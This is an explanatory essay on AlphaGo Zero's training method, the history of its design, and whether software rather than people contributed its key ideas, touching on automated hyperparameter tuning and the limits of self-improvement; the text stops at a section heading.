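# AlphaGo Zero and whether AI systems can design their own improvements

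## What did AlphaGo Zero teach itself, and what did it leave to people?

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented it in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in the journal *Nature*, described how it had learned. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had started by imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and after a day and a half was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. But people had designed the way it learned, as Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told the news agency AFP at the time. He added that software that suggested such designs would be a reason to start worrying.

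### Go, and how a program learns it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the other side surrounds and captures it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules take a few minutes to learn, but the game is difficult because it has so many possible positions. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), puts the number at 10¹⁷⁰ in *From games to biology and beyond*, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can work through them all, so a program needs something like judgement about which moves are worth considering and which side is ahead.

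In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network supplies that judgement. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. This one takes the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. The architecture, meaning which parts the network has and how they connect, stays fixed during training while the weights change. The weights are random at first, and so is the play. Training adjusts them a little at a time, using a learning rule, or update rule, that specifies how experience changes them.

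The program chooses moves by tree search rather than simply playing the move the network rates highest. It considers its own moves, the opponent's answers, its replies to those answers, and so on along a branching tree. The full tree is far too big to follow, so the program concentrates on the branches that it has learned from earlier play to rate as promising, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explains. AlphaGo uses a kind called Monte Carlo tree search. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated lines of play before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly or that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that evaluation into the score of every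 move along the way. The program is most likely to play the moves with the most visits.

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played both sides of each game, which is called self-play. The learning rule then adjusted the network's weights so that its initial evaluation of a position came closer to the result of the search and the actual outcome of the game.

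AlphaGo Zero also had many hyperparameters, settings that ordinary training does not change. A recent textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), uses AlphaGo Zero's as its example. They include 25,000 self-play games in each round, 1,600 simulations per move, and a win threshold of 55 per cent. A new version of the network took over producing training games only if it won more than that share of its test games against the current best version.

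### Four programs and two matches

Silver and colleagues distinguish four versions of AlphaGo and rate them on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Version | Best-known result | Human games in training | Chips in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs (graphics chips) | 3,144 |
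| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master already had AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design, but its training began from human games, and it kept some hand-built descriptions of the board from the earlier programs. In May 2017, an updated Master won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player (Le Roux, 2017, *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*, AFP).

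AlphaGo Zero's two headline results come from separate training runs, each starting from random weights. In the shorter run, the program trained for 72 hours on 4.9 million games of self-play. It then won 100 games to 0 against the same version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits of that match. For the longer run, DeepMind's researchers increased the number of repeated blocks in the network from 20 to 40 and trained it for about 40 days on 29 million games. This larger version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

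The match and the ratings agree fairly well. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of *d* points has a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts about 87 wins in 100. How the scale relates to human players is less certain, because ratings based on games between related programs tend to be too high. Silver and colleagues tried to correct for this by including the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They also rated the 40-day network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, a little below AlphaGo Fan's and more than 2,000 points below the full program's.

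After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures greedily, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It found corner sequences that professionals have long used, then came to prefer variants that nobody had known. It understood "ladders", chains of captures that can run across the board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human learners pick up.

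None of that came from people. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the game that they did supply: the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game; the 19-by-19 size of the board, which they matched in the network's input; and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means.

### October 2017

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) emphasized this independence, writing that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and that the program had become "its own teacher". They described it as a step toward a long-standing ambition of the field, superhuman performance "with no human input". As a claim about knowledge of Go, this is nearly right. Some headlines went further. The Guardian's story ran in the South China Morning Post as *‘It’s able to create knowledge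 itself’*, which is defensible given the new corner sequences. Quanta Magazine's headline, which said that the program learned to learn, is harder to defend, because that would mean it had improved its own learning rule, and DeepMind's researchers wrote the rule by which AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

Outside experts were impressed but mostly doubted that the result would apply widely. In *A big step for AI*, Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who wrote the commentary that *Nature* printed alongside the paper, counted AlphaGo Zero among the biggest advances in applied reinforcement learning, while noting that its new training method combined some familiar parts. He also addressed the press's interest in machines against humans, saying that "this is not the beginning of any end" because the program was "extremely limited in what it knows and in what it can do", even compared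 with animals. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, said that five million practice games was vastly more than Lee Sedol had needed. In Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicted that the approach would not work for problems that lack a clear objective, such as language understanding. That prediction has not held up well. Hassabis says that Google's current Gemini models, which handle language among much else, use some of the techniques that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo.

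All three were talking about how many things a program like this could do. Sandberg began there too, telling Le Roux that the program's ability to learn alone "might appear creepily autonomous" but that specialised skill differs from the general-purpose kind that humans have. Sandberg then said that AlphaGo was not programming itself. Humans had come up with the clever insights, "not any piece of software suggesting that this approach would be good", and Sandberg "would start to get worried when that happens".

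There are two claims in this. The first, that people supplied the insights, is about 2017 and can be checked against what DeepMind published. The second, that software supplying them would be a reason to worry, is a judgement about the future, and it could be wrong even if the first is right. Software might suggest good methods for years without harm, or some danger might arise without software suggesting any. Sandberg's condition is also fairly mild, because software would meet it by suggesting an approach, even if it never tested or adopted one. The thresholds that AI companies and governments have since written are more elaborate.

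Read literally, the condition had nearly been met already, because software had suggested changes that made AlphaGo better. Before the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind's engineers ran an automatic optimiser over AlphaGo's hyperparameters. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), the settings it found raised the program's win rate in self-play games from 50 to 66.5 per cent, a gain of about 120 Elo points, and the tuned version played in Seoul. Presumably Sandberg would not have counted this, since better settings are not a new "approach". If so, whether a system meets the condition depends on which part of it the software improves.

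### Four things that can improve

A learning system can improve its weights, its hyperparameters, its learning rule and architecture, or its choice of what to work on. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that classical learning theory lets a system's parameters, such as its weights, adapt but treats the update rule, the architecture and the rule for selecting changes as fixed in advance. Their own scheme for self-modifying systems has five axes, including the hardware and memory a system runs on and the filter that approves its modifications. It is finer than the four-part list above in most respects, but it puts hyperparameter schedules and update rules on a single axis. For AlphaGo it is better to separate them, because software tuned many of the hyperparameters and people wrote the update rule.

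AlphaGo Zero's training changed the weights. In the three-day run it did so 700,000 times, using 2,048 board positions each time, and nobody intervened.

*Learning to Play* says Bayesian optimisation was used to choose AlphaGo Zero's hyperparameters in general. This method builds a statistical estimate of how performance depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next settings to try. In the original account, Silver and colleagues used such an optimiser only for the tree search settings. They tuned these with a network from a preliminary run, and again before the 40-day run. For the training settings, they followed practice in image recognition. Either way, the tuning was done before the run it was for. One small exception was the threshold for resigning a lost game, which an automatic routine chose during training. The routine played a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and kept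 wrongful resignations below 5 per cent. Resigning early saved computing time, but choosing the threshold seems little more than housekeeping.

The learning rule and the architecture were the same in the last hour of a run as in the first. A survey of self-improving AI systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, offers a compact way to write this down:

X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

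Here X is whatever is being improved, Φ is the feedback, k counts the rounds, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes and decides which to keep. For AlphaGo Zero, X is the set of weights, Φ is the results of the searches and finished games, and I is the training procedure that people wrote. The formula allows the improver to change between rounds, but AlphaGo Zero's never did. Liu and colleagues warn that a system can keep producing better agents while its way of improving them stays fixed, so better agents alone don't show that the ability to improve has grown. AlphaGo Zero is close to a borderline case because stronger weights made the search stronger, and a stronger search made better training examples, but the same procedure governed this loop throughout.

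That leaves direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to work on, what counts as success and which results to trust. DeepMind's researchers picked Go, defined success as winning, decided not to use human games, and chose the opponents that would show whether the idea had worked. Hassabis draws a related distinction about Move 37, a play in the second game against Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. The move was a new idea within Go, but Hassabis thinks true invention would require a system that could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo Zero's training could change how the program played, but not the game or the reward for winning it.

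## What made AlphaGo Zero stronger, and who or what thought of it?

Between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's researchers stopped training the program on human games, the change that got most of the attention. They also gave it a new learning rule, a new kind of network and a simpler search. Who or what deserves the credit depends partly on how much each change contributed, which the published experiments show only in part.

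### How the search trains the network

Silver and colleagues write the network's two outputs for a position s as (p, v) = f(s), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is the forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At every position in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

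This is a version of a selection rule called PUCT. Q is the move's average evaluation so far, and U is a bonus for exploring. Within the bonus, P is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have visited it, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c_puct sets how much the program explores. While a move has few visits, its bonus is large, and the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As visits increase, the bonus shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the average evaluation.

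An invented example shows how this produces training material. Suppose that only three moves are worth considering and that c_puct is 1.5.

| Move | P | Visits after 100 simulations | Q | U | Q + U | Visits after 1,600 simulations | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 160 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1,424 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.01 |

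The network rates A twice as likely as B, so A gets most of the early visits. But the simulations that tried B have turned out better, and B now has the highest total, so the 101st simulation tries B, as do most of the later ones. Dividing the final visit counts by 1,600 gives a new list of probabilities, π, which the network is trained to match. This training pushes it towards B. Since the network uses the same weights for every position, the correction also carries over to similar positions.

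The learning rule adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast v with z, the result of the game for the player to move. If the network forecast 0.2 in the example and that player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term grows as the network's probabilities move away from the target. With the numbers above it is 1.15, and it would fall to 0.38 if the two lists matched. The third term adds a small penalty for large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

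With random weights, the first searches are worth very little except near the end of a game, where simulations reach finished positions that the program can score by the rules. One would therefore expect the program to learn the endgame first and the opening last. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this in an open-source reimplementation by a team at Facebook AI Research. The opening lagged only slightly, and the middle game and the endgame improved at nearly the same rate. Tian, Ma and colleagues suspect that the network's structure lets it get easy positions right early, whatever the stage of the game.

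Training on its own games could also make a program's play too narrow. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each option. After that, it always played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25 per cent, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examined moves to which the network had given very low probabilities.

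### What each change was worth

AlphaGo Master, which came between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, had some of the changes but not others.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Imitating human games | Imitating human games | Random weights |
| How it then learned to choose moves | Policy gradients | Training towards search results | Training towards search results |
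| Network | Two, plain convolutional | One, residual | One, residual |
| Input | Stones and hand-built features | Stones and hand-built features | Stones only |
| Roll-outs in the search | Yes | Yes | No |

Policy gradients are a trial-and-error method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the board. In a residual network, which is usually also convolutional, each block of layers adds its output to its input. Each block then only has to learn a correction, which makes much deeper networks trainable. Roll-outs are quick, crude games that the program plays from a position to the end to see which side tends to win.

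DeepMind measured the changes to the network most carefully. Its researchers trained four versions, covering each combination of plain or residual and separate or combined, on the last two million games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. They then tested each version in AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. Switching from plain to residual networks added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added around 600 more, although it made the program slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves. Part of the benefit was speed, since one network takes less computation than two. Silver and colleagues think the larger benefit came from making the combined network learn a single description of the board that served both purposes.

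The experiment has two limits. The plain networks had 12 layers and the residual ones had 39 in their main stack, so the first 600-point gain reflects depth as well as the residual design. All four networks also learned from games that a finished AlphaGo Zero had already played, so the results show which design learned best from good data, which may not be the design that would have improved fastest from random play.

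In a second comparison, DeepMind trained the same architecture to predict moves in amateur games on KGS, an online Go server. On professional games, this network matched the human player's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so predicting human moves is evidently a different skill from playing well. The self-taught network also became better at predicting the winners of professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

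This comparison mixes the effect of human data with the effect of a different training target, although it is often taken as a judgment on human data alone. The human-trained network learned from the single move an amateur had played in each position, while the self-taught network learned from the results of a search that was stronger than the network itself. A cleaner test would start one network from human games and another from random weights, then train both by the same self-play. Master was trained much like the first of these, but it also kept the hand-built features and rollouts.

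Silver and Hassabis single out "the algorithmic change" as what made AlphaGo Zero much more powerful and efficient, but DeepMind published no test in Go that changed only the learning rule. The best support for their claim comes from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber of University College London used nearly the same learning rule, called Expert Iteration, which treats the tree search as an expert and the network as its apprentice. They compared it with the policy-gradient method that DeepMind had used for the first AlphaGo, giving both methods the same architecture and starting weights and running each five times. Expert Iteration produced stronger networks and learned faster and more steadily.

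Anthony and colleagues also tested the effect of learning from visit counts, as AlphaGo Zero does. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to predict the full distribution of visits, like π in the example above. The two were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, but the second was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. A plausible reason is that a network trained on visit counts is penalized only slightly for confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally. These results come from a 9-by-9 board, so they support the direction of DeepMind's claim but not any particular Elo gain in Go.

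There are no separate figures for the hand-built features, the roll-outs or the amount of computing. David Silver, who led the research, told reporters that the result showed that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume when they think of big data and massive computation (quoted in Le Roux). That is fair as a comparison with AlphaGo Lee, which trained for months and needed twelve times as many chips to play. But training AlphaGo Zero still took a lot of computation, which Anthony and colleagues put at roughly 100,000 times what they had used themselves. The total is unknown because DeepMind did not say how many machines produced the self-play games.

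### What the ratings can and cannot show

Another way to divide the credit is by Elo rating. AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Master had already gained 1,119 of those points, or 77 per cent, before DeepMind dropped the human data. By this measure, learning without human data, the feature in the paper's title, accounts for at most the last 327 points.

I would not put much weight on the exact split, and neither should anyone who wants to know what human data was worth.

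The step from Master to Zero removed the human games, the hand-built features and the roll-outs together, and removing any of the three could have helped or hurt. The two programs may also have differed in size. The Zero network rated at 5,185 points had 40 blocks, and DeepMind did not say how many Master had. Training time is less of a concern, because Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) say in a footnote to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Master and Zero both trained for about 100 times as long as the eight hours a later program needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee, or about 33 days.

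The earlier step, from Lee to Master, also changed several things at once. It introduced the new learning rule and the new network together, and it cut the hardware used in play from 48 TPUs to 4, which meant less search. In ELF OpenGo, doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo points, so Master's better design was probably worth more than its 1,119-point lead over Lee.

The figures also don't add up. In DeepMind's own comparison, the two network changes added more than 1,200 Elo points, which is more than the whole gap between Lee and Master. Taken literally, this would leave none of the gap for the new learning rule to explain. More likely, the contributions overlap, and Elo gains from one set of games don't transfer exactly to another.

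Even the distinction between human data and self-play is blurred. Master's training began with human games, but most of its knowledge seems to have come from elsewhere. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports that Silver told a forum in Wuzhen in May 2017, five months before the AlphaGo Zero announcement, that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best training data available. Human games had already lost much of their importance as a starting point by the time AlphaGo Zero dropped them.

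Judging by the ratings, most of the improvement came with a new learning rule and a new network. A program with both beat the best program that had used human games, without using any itself. The learning rule and the network therefore matter more to the question of credit than the absence of human data.

### Where the ideas came from

People devised all the main components of AlphaGo Zero before it was built. Its learning rule is a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. Silver and colleagues trace that scheme to a 1960 book by Ronald Howard. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, for Go. That year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a principled way to balance promising moves against neglected ones, and Christopher Rosin's 2011 work was the basis for PUCT. Kaiming He and three colleagues designed residual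 networks to recognise images.

Learning from self-play is older still. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used it in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached master level with it in the 1990s. In Go, two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Silver helped develop RLGO.

Others had come close to the central idea. In 2003, Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr used simple simulated games to find good moves and then trained a policy to pick those moves. In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a neural network to copy a tree search that played Atari games, but they never put the trained network back into the search, so the search did not improve. AlphaGo Lee contained part of the loop. Its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played, and DeepMind repeated this several times. AlphaGo Zero extended the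 loop to the choice of moves, used one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions, and started from random play.

In an interview on the AI Podcast, *AlphaZero and Self Play (David Silver, DeepMind)*, Silver says that the algorithm came to him complete while he was on honeymoon, before the match with Lee Sedol. The team was too busy preparing for the match to try it. AlphaGo suffered from what he calls delusions, positions that it badly misjudged, and he thought that the only general cure was to let the program discover and correct its own errors through more reinforcement learning. He reasoned that if this could repair a strong program, it might also make a strong program out of one that started by playing at random. He gave self-play alone about a 50/50 chance of matching the earlier programs.

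This is one person's recollection, given years later, and stories of sudden inspiration tend to leave out a lot of groundwork. But the timing of Expert Iteration supports the broader point that people could reach the idea from work already published. Anthony and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an independent version of their own algorithm. They published their first version, which had no value network, after DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* but before the journal published it, so neither group could have copied the other's published work.

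Anthony's team used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing, but their program still went from random play to beating MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Their program won 75.3 per cent of games when both sides ran 10,000 search iterations per move, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many.

### The knowledge that people left in

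People also supplied a little knowledge of Go: the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and its symmetries. Silver and colleagues chose Tromp-Taylor scoring because, unlike human scoring rules, it gives a definite result even if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. They also used the fact that swapping the colours changes nothing apart from the points White gets for moving second.

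AlphaGo Zero was given very little knowledge of Go. All earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid this beginner's mistake.

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it made no use of rotations and reflections of the board, since chess and shogi don't have those symmetries. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, and it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without losing any. Its training used a lot of hardware, with 5,000 TPUs generating the self-play games.

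Knowledge of how to make a program learn contributed much more, as other teams discovered when they tried to repeat the result. *Learning to Play* says that DeepMind published the values of many hyperparameters but not always the reasons for them, and that other groups spent a lot of time on tuning. Some values were missing altogether. Tian and colleagues could not find c_puct, the exploration constant, in either paper, so they had to choose it by experiment. They settled on 1.5, and shortened training runs with 0.5 and 5.0 did clearly worse. Another missing constant keeps parallel searches from crowding onto the same moves. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.1, the program won only 22 per cent of its games against the standard version.

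The team also had a problem that tuning constants would not have solved. Early in training, their network overestimated White's chances, so the program resigned too soon when it played Black. The games became short and similar, and the network might have learned its own mistake from them. To correct this, the team trained it on equal numbers of wins by Black and White.

With such repairs and nine days of training on 2,000 GPUs, the method worked. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, although it still made mistakes with ladders. This is good evidence that DeepMind's account of the algorithm was essentially complete and that the strength came from the published ideas. The replication also required a person to notice when the training was going wrong and work out why.

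Silver says that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in shogi the first time the team ran it, with no adjustments. This is compatible with the trouble that others had, because people first had to find settings that worked for Go, and nearly all of those settings then carried over to the other games.

People also kept improving the method. AlphaZero dropped the 400-game test that each new network had to pass in AlphaGo Zero and used the latest network instead. Expert Iteration had never had such a test. Tian and colleagues compared the two procedures on small networks with 12 hours of training each, and the AlphaZero version won 100 games to 0. They attribute this to speed, since self-play no longer has to wait for the test. AlphaGo Zero's designers had added the test as a precaution, but it kept the system well below its possible speed, and nothing in the system's training could have removed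 it.

### What the optimiser contributed

All this supports the first of Sandberg's two claims, that people, not software, came up with the clever insights behind AlphaGo Zero. The best evidence against it is the automatic tuning of AlphaGo's hyperparameters, which made AlphaGo noticeably stronger.

DeepMind's engineers had first tried to tune the settings one at a time. For each value of each setting, the program played 1,000 games against a fixed opponent, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Six settings with five possible values each would have taken more than eight days. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games because its statistical model, here a Gaussian process, draws on all the earlier trials and also estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The optimiser then tries the combination x with the highest expected improvement:

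EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

In this formula, f(x) is the unknown win rate with the settings x, f* is usually the best result so far, and E is the average over the model's probability distribution for f(x). A combination of settings can score well because the model predicts a high win rate, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the true win rate could be high. The program plays 50 games with the proposed settings, the optimiser adds the result to its model, and the process repeats for up to a few hundred rounds.

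In two rounds of design work before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning between 3 and 10 search settings in this way raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50 per cent to 63.2 per cent in one round and 64.4 per cent in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The effect was larger for the fast versions of AlphaGo, which spent only about a quarter of a second on each move and produced training games for the networks. Four of these versions gained 300, 285, 145 and 129 points. The gains accumulated because stronger fast versions produced better training games, and because the engineers passed the tuned settings on to the team building the next version.

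*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* gives two accounts of the best-known figure, the rise to a 66.5 per cent win rate. The abstract attributes it to tuning the latest version of the program before the match. In the body, it is the win rate of a version with an optimised schedule for dividing its thinking time, playing against one that always took 30 seconds per move. If the body is right, the gain of about 120 points came from better use of thinking time. Either way, each round of tuning added roughly 100 points, while each of the two network changes added about 600.

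The optimiser found settings that no person had thought of, which is more interesting for Sandberg's claim. They were very different from the ones the engineers had chosen by hand. Many of the settings also depended on each other, so in some cases nobody could have reached the best combination by adjusting only one or two at a time.

The results also influenced the design. AlphaGo judged positions by mixing two estimates, one from the value network and one from roll-outs, and the optimiser could change the proportions. As the program developed, the optimiser gave more and more weight to the value network. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, this eventually led the team to abandon roll-outs. Master still used them, but dropping them was one of the simplifications that set AlphaGo Zero apart.

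A related episode shows how the engineers and the optimiser divided the work. The engineers suspected that the best mixture of the two estimates changed during a game, so they wrote a formula that let it depend on the move number and on how often the search had visited a position. Tuning went badly at first because two of the formula's constants were so closely linked that changing one spoiled the other. The engineers then saw in a plot of the results that all the good solutions weighted the estimates nearly equally around move 150. They rewrote the formula around that move, and the tuning worked. The optimiser set the influence of the visit count to zero, so the engineers learned that they could leave it out.

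In both cases, software produced evidence that part of a design was unnecessary, but people had decided to make the mixture adjustable, noticed the trend, and concluded that roll-outs could go. Whether the software deserves credit for a suggestion depends on one's criteria, but this is the closest any program came to shaping AlphaGo Zero's approach. Software clearly did not suggest the most important changes. The optimiser could reduce the weight of the roll-outs because the engineers had made that weight a setting. They had no setting for training the network towards the results of its own search, so tuning could not have turned AlphaGo Lee into AlphaGo Zero.

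## Why could AlphaGo Zero not redesign itself, and what would count as doing so?

The optimiser that tuned AlphaGo could change some of the program's settings, but AlphaGo Zero's own training could not change any. Its network outputs only move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result, so no choice of weights could have made it propose a learning rule.

The network also had no information about how it was learning. Its input described the board and the last few moves. Separate training software set the size of each weight change and the penalty for large weights. Silver and colleagues describe two other components that ran alongside this software, one producing self-play games and one testing new versions of the network. All three used the network, but it could not alter any of them.

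The reward also did not favour better learning. If a change to the weights had made the network easier to train later, that benefit would not have been rewarded, because the only reward was for winning the current game. The test for new versions was also based only on wins, so a version that won only half its test games would not have gone on to produce training games, however promising it was.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) addressed the puzzle of how a machine with fixed rules can change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", and compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In AlphaGo Zero, the weights correspond to the lesser rules and the training software to the Constitution. Unlike the Constitution, however, the training software had no procedure for amending itself.

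### The cost of testing a design

DeepMind could have added an outer program that rewrote the training software, ran each version and kept the ones that produced stronger players. But the only way to test a learning rule is to train a program with it. At three days per run, testing 1,000 designs one after another would take more than eight years. With 40-day runs, it would take almost 110 years. Running the tests in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computing. Facebook's replication used 2,000 GPUs for nine days, so a thousand runs of that size would need 18 million GPU-days.

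Training used feedback to adjust the weights 700,000 times in three days, nearly three times a second, while the same period would have given only one result for a design. Quick feedback also explains why DeepMind could tune the search settings automatically. The optimiser tested each combination in 50 games with a network that was already trained, whereas testing a learning rule in the three-day run took 4.9 million games.

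Smaller networks and shorter runs reduce the computation such tests need, and Facebook's team used both when it compared the two procedures for accepting new networks. With 12-hour runs, 1,000 tests in sequence would still take 500 days. Short tests can also lead to the wrong choice of design. In DeepMind's comparison, the network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day, so a test that ended before then would have favoured training on human games.

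People face the same constraints, and they manage by testing very few designs. Turing expected this when he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and then trying another to see whether it learned better. He compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. David Silver arrived at AlphaGo Zero in much this way, by trying to fix AlphaGo's delusions. An outer program without such judgement would have gone through many more failed runs.

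### Marcus, Sutton and the designer's share

DeepMind's paper said that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it did not. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be something minimal, such as an operation that adjusts weights in response to rewards. AlphaGo Zero had much more. Tree search contributed to both a and r, and Marcus also counts the convolutional layers and the rules, board layout and symmetries that DeepMind supplied.

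Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which worked from the pixels and the score, without built-in rules, tree search or knowledge of symmetries. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and that it failed, but he offers no evidence. He assumes that it would have failed, and infers that part of AlphaGo's strength came from the structure the Atari program lacked.

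The case for tree search does not depend on that assumption, since AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search. The case for the symmetries is weak, since AlphaZero played well without them.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a very different conclusion from the same programs in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that for 70 years AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method with much more computing overtakes them. In chess, the winning method in 1997 was massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Go followed the same pattern as chess about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search.

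Sutton and Marcus both accept that AlphaGo Zero needed tree search, and neither thinks the program invented it. Search is one of Sutton's two favoured general methods, along with learning, and tree search is Marcus's main example of built-in machinery. They disagree about what researchers should do next. Marcus wants AI systems to start with more structure, while Sutton would leave out even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. AlphaZero's results support Sutton on symmetries. Convolution is a better example for Marcus, and even Sutton includes it among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems keep.

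In Sutton's argument, people still design the methods. He says that they should "build in only the meta-methods", meaning methods that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and that the discovering should be done "by our methods, not by us". The designer then supplies a different kind of knowledge, as AlphaGo's history shows: DeepMind removed the hand-built features and the roll-outs, but its researchers wrote the new learning rule.

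By the same argument, if researchers' ideas about Go held programs back, their ideas about learning may do so too, and an automated search might eventually find better learning rules than people do. Someone would still have to write the search, but it could be much simpler than the rules it found, just as AlphaGo Zero's training software is much simpler than the Go knowledge it produced. Sutton's main premise, that computing keeps getting cheaper, also weakens the objection that such a search would cost too much. If the price of computing halved every two years, 1,000 training runs would cost about as much after 20 years as one does today.

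### From Lovelace to Samuel

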